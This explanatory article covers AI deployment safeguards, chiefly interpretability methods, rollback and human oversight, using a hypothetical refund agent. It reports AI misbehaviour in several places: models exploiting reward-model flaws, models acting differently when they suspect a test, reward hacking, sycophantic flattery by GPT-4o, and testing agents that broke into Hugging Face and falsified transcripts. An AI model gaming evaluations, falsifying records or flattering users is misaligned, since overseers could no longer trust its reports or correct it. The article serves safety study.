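# Interpretability, rollback and human oversight: the safeguards skipped when AI is rushed into production

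## What the safeguards do and what it means to skip one

An AI system is in production when it serves real users or acts on real data, rather than running in a test. A safeguard is a part of the system, or of how people operate it, meant to prevent, reveal, limit or reverse harm. Interpretability, rollback and human oversight are all safeguards. Interpretability methods use a model's inputs, internal workings or outputs to find out why it behaves as it does. Rollback returns a system to an earlier state, and human oversight lets people approve, watch and stop what the system does. A product can run for a long time without any of them, so they are easy to leave out under deployment pressure, meaning deadlines, competition, and cost or adoption targets that reward releasing sooner.

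### How a model is made, released and updated

A present-day AI system is built around a model, usually a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers make a model. They first collect and clean a very large body of text, images or other data. During pre-training, they feed the model billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model, for instance by rewarding outputs that people prefer and penalising others, and alternate between refining and testing until it meets their specification.

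No one writes down the rules that a finished model follows. When ordinary software refuses a request, an engineer can look for the line of code responsible, but a model has only its weights to inspect, and researchers still understand its inner workings poorly.

A model becomes a usable system when developers join it to other components. In an example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that adds a chat interface, web access and content processing. The company that deploys a system is often not the laboratory that trained the model. A retailer, for example, may build its customer service on a laboratory's model that it reaches over the internet. After release, the laboratory may train the model further, and the retailer may rewrite the system's instructions or connect a new database. The instructions, data connections, tools and settings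 make up the system's configuration, and a small edit to any of them can change the system's behaviour even when the model stays the same.

An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running commands or sending messages, over many steps. A chatbot produces text, and a person then decides what to do with it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written with its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, similarly distinguishes generative AI, which makes content for people to use, from agents, which can plan and act without a person stepping in. An agent that misreads a refund policy can therefore pay out money by mistake, whereas a chatbot would only give the customer bad information.

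### A refund desk with three safeguards

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refund requests. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, compares it with the shop's policy and either pays or refuses. On Monday the shop releases an updated version. By Wednesday customers with valid claims are complaining that they were refused refunds, and the agent has paid some other customers twice.

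Staff need interpretability to find out why the agent refused a request. They might change one detail of the request at a time, such as the order date or the tone of the message, and see which change gets the agent to pay. The shop's log may show that the agent refused the request at two in the afternoon without making the reason clear. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) separates auditability, whether people can reconstruct an agent's actions, from legibility, whether people can understand them.

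Model rollback means replacing a released model or configuration with an earlier version known to work. The practice comes from ordinary software. Hilton (2017) described Google's rule in *Reliable releases and rollbacks*. When a team reasonably suspects an error in a new release, it rolls back before investigating.

Restoring last week's version does not recover money that has already left the shop's account. That requires action reversal, which means undoing what an agent has already done, for example by restoring deleted data or cancelling a payment. People call both "rollback", but they need different mechanisms. Bengio and colleagues make whoever controls the agent's working environment responsible for halting the agent and, where necessary, reversing its effects.

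Human oversight includes human approval, monitoring and stop authority. Human approval means that a person must agree before a decision or action takes effect. For example, the shop might require a clerk's consent for any refund above €200. Monitoring means that people or software watch the running system for signs of failure or misbehaviour, such as a jump in refusals. Stop authority is both the recognised right and the technical means to halt the system. A night-shift worker who can see the stop button but fears a reprimand for pressing it has the means but lacks the recognised right.

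The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk, and the European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text of the rule. The people overseeing such a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state. The rule also mentions automation bias, a weakness of human oversight in which people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

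Any check on an agent, human or automatic, can make two kinds of error. Its false negative rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks. If a clerk sees 100 improper refund requests and approves 10 of them, the false negative rate is 10%. If the same clerk rejects 50 of 1,000 proper requests, the false positive rate is 5%. A stricter clerk will usually have a lower false negative rate but a higher false positive rate.

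### Three ways of skipping a safeguard

An organisation can skip a safeguard by never building it. For example, a shop might connect an AI agent directly to its payment account and keep no copy of last week's configuration. An organisation can also build a safeguard but leave it off, as when a manager disables the approval step in the payment software because the queue is growing. Or the safeguard may be in place but ineffective, because a clerk clicks "approve" every few seconds without reading, or because the rollback procedure stopped working when somebody reorganised the customer database.

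Existing standards include the elements of this division but do not set it out. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. Its *AI RMF Core* (2023) says that mechanisms to supersede, disengage or deactivate a system that departs from its intended use should be "in place and applied", with responsibilities for them "assigned and understood". An organisation can fall short of this by not building the mechanism or by not switching it on. If staff do not understand that halting the system is their job, the mechanism may exist in form only.

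The last case, a safeguard that exists in form only, is the hardest to find. Teams can find a missing safeguard by listing the system's features and a disabled one by checking the settings, but a safeguard in form only passes both checks. People discover that it doesn't work when they try to use it. For that reason, Hilton advised teams that had not rolled back for a few weeks to do so on purpose, while the new release was still working well.

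Human approval weakens in a similar way. Bengio and colleagues report that the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity both identified approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, because users get used to confirmation prompts and start accepting them without scrutiny. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, an interviewee complained that too many people treat oversight as a cure-all and stop worrying once a human looks over the output. Permission checks can also be ineffective. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, a customer-support agent keeps relying on authorisations from start-up for sensitive operations that should need a fresh check each time.

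Leaving out a safeguard is not always a mistake. The EU rule requires oversight in proportion to a system's risks, its autonomy and the context in which it is used, and NIST states that its list of actions is not a checklist. For example, an agent with access to a shop's bank account needs an emergency stop, while a tool that drafts product descriptions for an editor hardly needs one.

When two companies share responsibility, each may also assume that the other is handling oversight. The EU rule allows the provider to build oversight measures into the system, or to identify measures for the deployer to put in place. The shop generally cannot inspect the weights of a model it uses over the internet, and the laboratory does not decide which refunds need a clerk.

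### How this differs from testing before release

Pre-release testing is meant to catch faults before they reach users. Rollback and human oversight are meant to deal with the faults that testing misses.

There are good grounds for that assumption. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which draws on three workshops and 87 papers, points out that developers mostly run their tests in controlled environments, which cannot reproduce the variety of real use. An AI system may also respond differently to the same input on different occasions, so passing a test once does not guarantee passing it again. Some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that performance in tests before release does not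 reliably predict usefulness or risk afterwards.

Ordinary software has a milder form of the same problem. Hilton describes a bug that affects only users whose names contain an apostrophe. A tester could easily miss it, and it might barely show in the overall error figures until most of the service was running the new version. Google's *Canarying Releases* states that even a fully automated release process will not catch every defect before real traffic arrives. The usual answer is a canary release, in which the operator gives the new version to a small share of users and widens the release only if measurements stay good. This is a test in production, so it needs monitoring to judge the result and rollback to withdraw the new version if it fails.

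Interpretability is useful before release because it may show that the refund agent is responding to the wrong feature of a request, and the shop can then hold that version back. After release, it helps explain a fault that customers have already run into.

### A simple accounting of loss

The refund example can be put into a formula. Let r be the harm that the faulty version does per hour. The harm continues until somebody notices it, somebody decides what to do, and the staff take the faulty version out of service. Afterwards the shop undoes a share u of the damage. The loss from this one failure is

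L = r × (time to notice + time to decide + time to revert) × (1 − u)

If the double payments cost €200 an hour, and the shop takes 30 hours to notice them, 5 to decide and 1 to revert, the damage comes to €7,200. Recovering a quarter of it leaves a loss of €5,400.

| Term | Safeguards that change it |
|---|---|
| r, harm per hour | Human approval; canary release; interpretability, when it reveals a fault before release |
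| Time to notice | Monitoring |
| Time to decide | Stop authority; interpretability, when staff need the cause before they can act |
| Time to revert | Model rollback; a working stop control |
| u, share of the damage that can be undone | Action reversal |

The three times add up, so the longest contributes most to the total. A shop that can restore last week's version in a minute gains little if nobody looks at the payments for 30 hours. The other two terms multiply that total. If a clerk reviews every payment and has a false negative rate of f, the harm per hour falls from r to f × r. If the clerk approves everything, f equals 1 and the harm per hour stays at r, so the review is a safeguard in form only.

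Interpretability is less clearly needed after release than the table suggests. A team that follows Google's rule and rolls back on reasonable suspicion does not need to know the cause first. An explanation matters more when last week's version may have the same fault, or when staff cannot tell whether the problem is in the agent or the order database.

The formula is an aid to thought, not an established law. The closest published formula is in *Know thy enemy*, a guide by Brown, a Google engineer, to ranking the risks that an online service faces. Brown adds the time to detect a failure to the time to repair it, then multiplies the sum by the expected number of failures a year and the share of users affected to get an expected loss in minutes of service. Because the inputs are often guesses, Brown recommends aiming only for the right order of magnitude. L concerns a single failure, so it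 has no term for how often failures happen, which is mainly what testing before release affects.

The formula also holds r constant, although an agent's errors can spread. In the scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an attacker who has compromised one component of the customer-support agent moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Harm per hour then rises with time, and a late discovery means more harm than the formula predicts. The formula also leaves out the tendency of the share u to shrink as the hours pass, because customers spend the money. For a leak of private data, u may be close to zero from the start.

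The response can itself do damage. Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* describes a global YouTube outage in which engineers tried a risky way of shedding load that did not fix the problem. Rolling back the refund agent would also remove whatever the new version did better. The formula omits that loss, the clerk's wages and the proper refunds that a cautious check delays. It also depends on somebody eventually noticing the error. If the agent wrongly refuses a customer who then gives up without complaining, the mistake may never appear in the shop's figures.

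## Interpretability: finding out why a model behaves as it does

Interpretability lets staff look for a fault in the model itself, without waiting for customers to complain. Some methods need only the model's inputs and outputs, while others need its activations, the numbers that the units of a neural network produce while processing an input. Unlike the weights, activations change from one request to the next.

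### Models simple enough to read

The most direct approach is to use a model that a person can read from end to end. A short list of if-then rules qualifies. So does an additive model, which works out a separate contribution for each input and adds them up:

risk score = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(blood pressure) + f₃(asthma) + …

Each f is a curve or a small table. A doctor can look at the curve for age, see how much risk the model adds between 50 and 70, and object if the shape makes no medical sense.

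*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how this kind of reading caught a dangerous error. In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. But a rule-learning program trained on the same data learned the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying.

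The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that their risk fell below that of other patients. A hospital that followed the rule might have sent patients with asthma home without the intensive care that had lowered their risk. The researchers feared that the neural network had learned the same pattern, along with others that nobody had spotted, so they chose logistic regression, a simpler and less accurate model whose terms they could inspect.

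Ordinary accuracy testing would not have caught this, because the asthma rule made predictions more accurate for the test patients, who had received the same kind of care as the training patients. The harm would have begun when doctors acted on the predictions. Caruana and colleagues later fitted an additive model to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients and found it about as accurate as the best uninterpretable methods they tried. This model also contained the asthma pattern, but an expert could see the term and delete or redraw it by hand.

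A readable model needs little computing, but somebody who knows the subject well must take the time to go through every term. In some tasks, it is also less accurate. The approach suits problems with a few dozen well-defined inputs. Nobody can read a language model with billions of weights this way, but a shop could use one only to extract the order date and amount from a message, then make the decision using ten written rules.

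### Tracing one decision to its inputs

When staff can't read the model, they can still investigate which parts of the input produced a particular output. Suppose the refund software gives each claim a refusal score between 0 and 1, and a customer's angry message about a 40-day-old order scores 0.90. An engineer changes the order's age and the message's tone, separately and together, and records the scores.

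| Age of order | Tone | Refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | calm | 0.10 |
| 40 days | calm | 0.40 |
| 10 days | angry | 0.30 |
| 40 days | angry | 0.90 |

The customer's score is 0.80 higher than that of a calm message about a recent order. To divide the 0.80 between age and tone, the engineer can start from the calm, recent case and change one thing at a time. Changing the age first adds 0.30, and then changing the tone adds 0.50. In the opposite order, tone adds 0.20 and age adds 0.60. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages the two orders:

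age = (0.30 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.45

tone = (0.50 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.35

The two shares add up to 0.80. The shop's policy has a time limit but no rule about tone, so the 0.35 share for tone suggests a fault.

The answer depends on the comparison. If the engineer had started from an angry message about a recent order, the whole difference of 0.60 would have been attributed to age and none to tone. The number of combinations also grows quickly, from four runs of the model for two inputs to more than a million for 20, so software for this purpose usually tests only a sample.

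A single diagnosis may take one engineer an afternoon and requires no access to the model's internals, so attribution is practical for a shop that rents its model over the internet. Diagnosing an agent is harder because the refusal may come after a dozen steps. The same message may also lead to payment on one run and refusal on the next, so the engineer has to repeat every variant many times.

Asking the agent why it refused is even easier. A language model will readily produce a reason, but that reason may not be what determined the decision. The same doubt applies to monitoring software that relies on the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

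### Reading a concept from the activations

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations and estimates whether some concept is present. To build one that detects harmful requests, an engineer collects a few thousand messages, labels each as harmful or harmless, runs them through the model and records the activations at a chosen layer. The engineer then fits one weight for each activation. For a new message with activations h₁ to hₙ, the probe calculates

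score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces the false negative rate and raises the false positive rate, as with the clerk who checks refunds.

An engineer can also find a concept's direction in the space of activations without fitting a probe, by averaging the activations over examples that contain the concept and subtracting the average over examples that do not. Researchers can then test whether the direction affects the model's behaviour by steering, which means adding or subtracting some amount of the direction while the model runs. This test matters because a probe alone shows only that information is present, and a model may carry information about the customer's tone without using it to decide the refund.

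Most of the work in building a probe is collecting good examples. A finished probe mostly reuses calculations the model already performs, and Google DeepMind described probes as "extremely cheap" in a 2025 discussion of where interpretability could be useful. The obvious alternative is to have a second language model read everything the first one produces. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) calls that slow and prohibitively expensive, and cites an Anthropic investigation of cybersecurity incidents that covered 481 million transcripts as an example of the volume involved. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the comparison.

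Probes can fail when conditions change. Henry (2026), who builds probes, describes in *Unread, Not Unreadable* a neuron in an older language model, BERT, that seemed to represent one simple concept. The pattern disappeared when researchers tried a different dataset. Henry also cites an attack by Bailey and colleagues that raised a probe's false negative rate to 100%, although the attackers needed access to the probe or control over the model's training. A probe may also detect the concept of cheating when the model does not intend to cheat.

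### Splitting activations into features

Probes find only the concepts researchers thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to identify concepts automatically. Researchers turned to them because single neurons often seemed to respond to unrelated things. Cammarata recounts in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that one neuron in a well-known image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

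A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train on a huge collection of activations from the first. It learns a long list of directions d, called features, and rebuilds each set of activations h from a few of them:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here f₁ is the strength of the first feature, and for any one input nearly all the strengths are zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the strengths. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could use thousands of features at once, and the result would be no easier to read than the original activations. After training, a person or another model reads the texts that activate each feature most and labels the feature accordingly, for example "refund deadline" or "insult".

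The penalty causes distortions of its own. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues tried to reduce them with a different design in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. The method moved quickly from toy models to commercial ones. According to Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the company's researchers extracted features from a one-layer model in October 2023 and from Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024.

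A newer method produces sentences instead of labelled features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of the model under study to turn an activation into a text description, and another copy to rebuild the activation from that text. The better the reconstruction, the more information the text must contain. But the training does not directly reward true descriptions, and a forum post, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, argues that the describing model can invent the thoughts an investigator is looking for.

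| Method | Staff | Computing | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable model | Subject expert to check every term | Small | The expert's review |
| Attribution to inputs | Engineer to choose and run the changes | One run per change, many more for agents | Short for a single decision |
| Probe | People to collect and label examples | Very small once built | Mostly the labelling |
| Sparse autoencoder | Specialists to train it and interpret features | Large at the start, and some again for each new model | Longest, as training and labelling come before any use |

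Specialists are also scarce. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people worked on applying interpretability to concrete safety problems.

A product can ship without most of these methods because they do none of the work that customers see. The refund agent pays claims at the same speed whether or not anyone has built a probe. Interpretability can also give a manager a reason to postpone the launch, for example if an engineer discovers that week that tone affects refunds. A company that rents its model usually has to leave probes and autoencoders to the lab that developed it.

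### Searching a model for a planted objective

An explanation is hard to judge when nobody knows the right one. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) got round this by training a language model to pursue a hidden goal and then asking other researchers to find it.

The goal was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during post-training, by exploiting their flaws. The researchers invented 52 flaws, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They trained the model on synthetic documents that described all the flaws, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited others that had appeared only in the documents, which suggested that it had learned a general objective rather than separate habits.

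Four teams then examined the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had its weights and training data. The fourth could only send prompts and read the replies, which is roughly the position of a business that rents a model. The fourth team failed to find the objective. The other three all found it, using techniques that included sparse autoencoders, adversarial prompts and searches of the training data.

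This is good evidence that access matters, but weaker evidence for interpretability. The successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, and searching the data for documents about flawed reward models could reveal the secret without anyone examining the model's activations. There were only four teams, and they knew there might be something to find. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later came closer to separating the value of access to the weights from that of access to the training data. On a benchmark with a deliberately misaligned model, AI agents with their text descriptions outperformed agents with other tools, and could succeed without the training data. Anthropic employees developed the method and reported its results, so a test by outsiders would be stronger evidence.

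### Use in decisions to release a model

The clearest examples of laboratories using interpretability before a release are in Anthropic's system cards, which report a model's tests and risks. The best known concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. According to Henry's summary of the card, researchers put the model through 100 scenarios designed to elicit harmful actions. It took no harmful actions, but in more than 80% of the scenarios it stated that it suspected a test.

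The researchers found directions in the model's activations that seemed to represent this suspicion. They found some by simply comparing a sentence that called a scenario fictional with the same sentence calling it real. When they steered the model away from these directions, it mentioned tests less often. Harmful actions reappeared in up to 8 or 9% of cases with some directions, but in most settings the rate was between 0 and 5%. Steering along random directions had neither effect, so disturbing the activations does not by itself explain the results.

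*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), by Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind, treats this as a case where a safety test had broken and interpretability repaired it. In their reading, the model had recognised the tests and deliberately chosen the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic drew a milder conclusion, that noticing a test mostly reminded the model of its principles. Even the worst steered result was slightly better than the previous model's roughly 11%. Interpretability therefore showed that the score of zero was misleadingly good, but not that the new model was worse than the one it replaced.

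In 2026 Anthropic used text descriptions of activations in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions revealed cases in which the model treated a situation as a test without saying so, which no one could have found by reading its output. They checked these cases with other methods, including changing the prompts.

By November 2026 Anthropic was systematically measuring models' awareness of being tested. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools went through the transcripts of an automated audit, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readings connected awareness of a test to a definite choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. In the forum post *Anthropic should measure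 the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objected that the card gives little idea of how much the awareness changed behaviour, or even in which direction. The criticism is fair, because a reader who wants to correct a safety score needs an estimate like the rough one from the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, which showed how much worse the model behaved when it was less aware of being tested.

Anthropic released all three models, so none of these findings stopped a launch. The company did revise its overall judgement in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". It attributed the change to incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, not to interpretability findings. So far, interpretability has more visibly affected Anthropic's confidence in its tests than its decisions about what to release.

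### Who uses the explanations

Engineers have been the main users of model explanations, though people often defend explanations as something owed to those a decision affects, such as a refused customer. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020) interviewed about 50 people at about 30 organisations. Most of the deployed explanation methods they heard about helped machine learning engineers debug their own models, and few reached the people affected.

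The interviews predate the spread of language-model agents, but recent uses at laboratories fit the same pattern, with a specialist reading the model's activations to help colleagues who train or test it. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes similar help for investigators. After Claude models took part in incidents that included attacks on real computer systems, Anthropic's interpretability team helped work out the causes, which often depended on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

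Google DeepMind argues that if a model inserts a security hole into monitoring code, a laboratory should respond very differently depending on whether the model was scheming or had made a mistake. The team thinks interpretability is better at gathering evidence about one such incident than at proving a whole model safe, because it tends to give qualitative insights and rarely gives complete or precise explanations.

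### How much an organisation loses by skipping it

A team with a fixed launch date might reasonably spend its last week on rollback and monitoring, since under Google's rule it can withdraw a bad release without knowing the cause. Interpretability is also the least mature of the safeguards, and some of the strongest evidence for this comes from interpretability researchers.

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders were useful for a practical task, detecting harmful requests. They trained detectors on 4,046 examples, some disguised with jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get round a model's refusals. They then tested the detectors on 3,850 examples from other sources, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. The team had expected detectors built from a few clean features to generalize best to these new examples.

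Instead, an ordinary linear probe on the raw activations was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar examples. A detector that used a single feature could not even fit its training data. One that used about 20 features fitted well but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar examples. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstruction, so the autoencoder was apparently losing information that mattered for the task. As a result, the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

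Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, likewise found that simpler methods could match sparse autoencoders at detecting false correlations and poor-quality data. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they admitted that they had repeatedly seen promising results, only to find that sparse autoencoders lost their advantage when compared with a stronger method. By December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned away from reverse-engineering whole networks. Its leader, Neel Nanda, told the podcast host Wiblin that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead.

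Trials with people also suggest that automation bias can persist when a model's predictions are explained. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases. Unaided, they were right 73% of the time. Predictions from a deliberately biased model reduced their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the clinicians also saw a heat map of the parts of the X-ray that the model had relied on, their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the small improvement could have been due to chance. In experiments on estimating apartment prices, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, found that people who could see a simple model's workings were worse at correcting its large mistakes,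 perhaps because they had too much information to take in.

These results undermine particular uses of interpretability more than the whole practice. The linear probe that beat the sparse autoencoders is also an interpretability method and takes far less compute, so the Google DeepMind experiment is a poor reason to go without probes. The autoencoders did help the team notice that its harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in a bracket, which a detector could have learned instead of harmfulness. The team thought it could probably have found this without them, given more time.

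The trials measured whether an explanation helps someone with the case in front of them, whereas researchers in the pneumonia project reviewed a model's rules before any patient depended on it and had time to ask why asthma appeared to be protective. A shop should therefore expect more from an engineer who examines 200 refusals before launch than from a clerk who gets a heat map with every claim.

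Lindsey's statement of priorities from December 2026 can support either side. Anthropic's team had long pursued a full account of how neural networks work, but it too moved towards research that might be useful at once or within 6 to 18 months. In doing so, it conceded much of the criticism. But Lindsey says the team changed course because the need for interpretability has grown. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models write down less of what they compute, methods that read only text will miss more.

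Researchers at Goodfire studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score by cheating on a task, for instance by copying a memorised solution. They found it in 50 to 96% of runs across three open models and three benchmarks. Their probes detected cases that a language model missed when reading the written reasoning. Goodfire is a vendor, but the models are open, so others can repeat the work.

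Researchers still disagree about how far interpretability can go. Cammarata, who also works at Goodfire, argues as a working hypothesis that most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights are now understandable without sparse autoencoders, and that researchers misread the early evidence of tangled concepts. Henry notes that the figures rest on preliminary audits. Anthropic was still refining sparse autoencoders in its *Circuits Updates* of June 2026. A company that doesn't fully break its model down into features is skipping a research project with uncertain benefits. It has less excuse for skipping a probe or an afternoon of changing inputs, which take little work and can find faults like the one in the refund example.

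An organisation may not be able to add interpretability after something goes wrong. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what had happened, mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. METR found that the agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The investigators could not run the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either.

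Henry searched METR's 91-page report and OpenAI's 51-page one for words such as "activation" and "interpretability" and found none. That does not prove that nobody looked inside the model. Google DeepMind's researchers concede that most current methods struggle with large models working through long tasks in complex environments. But activations disappear once a model finishes its calculation, and storing them all is impractical. Investigators can recover them only by running the same model again or by reading the output of probes installed beforehand.

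## Model rollback: returning to an earlier version

Investigators of the Hugging Face break-in could not run the main model involved. A company that wants to roll back also needs a model it can run, so the earlier version must still exist and work with everything around it. A single saved copy is often enough to restore an ordinary program, but an AI system has more parts, and people change them at different times.

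### What a company has to save

The shop's refund agent depends on the model's weights, its prompt and other configuration, the surrounding code and the format of the order database. If staff restore last week's weights but leave Monday's prompt in place, they create a combination nobody has tested. It is safer to save the whole set under one version number and restore it together.

Prompts and settings take up almost no space, but they are easy to overlook because a manager can often edit them in a web form without a new release. Google traces most of its incidents to new program versions or configuration changes, and it recommends small releases, which are easier to undo. If one of a dozen changes in a release is faulty, rolling back the release also removes the other eleven.

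A company that rents its model from an AI laboratory cannot save a copy of the weights. It can request a specific dated version, if the laboratory still offers it. If it always requests the newest version instead, the model can change without the company releasing anything, which leaves the company no release of its own to roll back.

Data formats cause a less obvious problem. Suppose Monday's agent needs a new column in the order database to hold the reason for each refusal. Last week's agent was not built to handle that column and may fail if the team rolls back to it. Hilton recommends three steps. The team first releases a version that can handle the new column but adds no features, then changes the database, and only then releases the version that uses the column. If that version fails, the team rolls back to the previous one, which already works with the changed database. An agent that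 keeps notes on past conversations needs similar care, because after a rollback the old version will read notes that the new one wrote.

### Moving users back

Large services run many copies of the same program, and software called a load balancer distributes requests among them. In the simplest rollback, operators replace the copies of the new version with copies of the old one, a few at a time so that the rest can keep handling requests.

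Blue/green deployment is faster. The company keeps two complete sets of copies, one for each version, and rolls back by pointing the load balancer at the old set. Google notes that this takes twice the resources. For a large language model, that means twice as many specialised chips, which is a strong reason to shut the old set down soon after a release.

A feature flag is a setting that lets developers switch part of a program on or off without installing a new version. The shop could install its new refund rules with the flag off, switch them on for a few customers, and switch them off again within seconds. Both sets of rules stay in the program, though, until somebody remembers to delete the old ones.

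Engineers under pressure often prefer to patch the new version and release it again. Hilton advises against this for faults that users can see. At Google, hurried patches have often failed to fix the problem or made it worse, and even a successful patch takes the system further from a known good version.

### Trying a version on a few users first

In a shadow run, the operator sends a copy of each real request to the new version but doesn't act on its answers, while the old version continues to serve users. The shop could compare 1,000 decisions by the two refund agents and ask a clerk to look at every disagreement, without the trial causing any wrong refusals.

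Shadow runs work better for single decisions than for long tasks. The shadow agent must not make real payments, so it needs a simulated payment tool, and a mistake in the simulation can cause errors in its later steps. Google similarly warns that artificial test traffic could lead a billing system to charge real credit cards. In a conversation, the customer is replying to the old version's messages, so a shadow run cannot show how people would react to the new version.

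A canary release does show that, at some risk to the users who receive the new version. In Google's example, the new version fails on 20% of requests. If it receives 5% of traffic, the failure rate for the whole service rises by only one percentage point, which limits the harm but also makes the fault hard to see. Operators therefore need separate figures for each version, covering the same hours, because a difference between Sunday's and Monday's figures may only reflect how people behave at weekends.

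Google suggests using perhaps a dozen measurements at most in a canary test, starting with those that best reflect trouble for users. If the limits on these measurements are too strict, good releases will keep failing the test, and operators may start to ignore it or turn it off. A release can also happen in stages, with a very small first group to catch crashes and a larger second group to detect subtler changes.

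Software can roll back a model automatically when the fault is measurable. For example, a trigger might restore the old version whenever the new one's error rate exceeds the old one's by two percentage points. Other triggers pause the release and call an engineer.

The evidence for canary releases comes mostly from companies that use them. Davidovich and Chamley's *Canary analysis* reports an estimate by Waze, the navigation app, that canaries can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services. At CloudKitchens, over 80% of service releases go through a canary, according to Dauginis and Chen's *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*. The CloudKitchens figure shows that a company can make canaries routine, but neither figure comes from a controlled comparison.

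### How many conversations a canary needs

Suppose a new version produces a serious fault in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, so that p = 0.0001. If conversations are independent, the chance that n of them contain no fault is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of at least one fault, that figure must fall to 0.05:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p = 30,000

A shop with 2,000 conversations a day that sends 5% of them to the new version collects 100 a day, so it would need 300 days to collect 30,000. A large laboratory would need far less time. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each held only one conversation a week, a 1% canary would collect 30,000 conversations in about an hour.

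Those 30,000 conversations give a good chance that the fault happens at least once, but somebody still has to recognise it. If the shop's monitoring detects a share d of the faulty conversations, the canary must cover 3 / (p × d) conversations, which is 300,000 when d is one in ten. If nobody measures this kind of fault and no customer complains, d is zero and a canary of any size will miss it.

Seeing a fault once does not prove that the new version caused it, either. If the old version has the fault in 1 of 10,000 conversations and the new one in 2 of 10,000, the shop needs about 270,000 conversations with each before the expected difference is three times its standard deviation. A canary also misses faults that its users never trigger, such as those that appear only after weeks of daily use.

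### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and made it sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive acts. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential.

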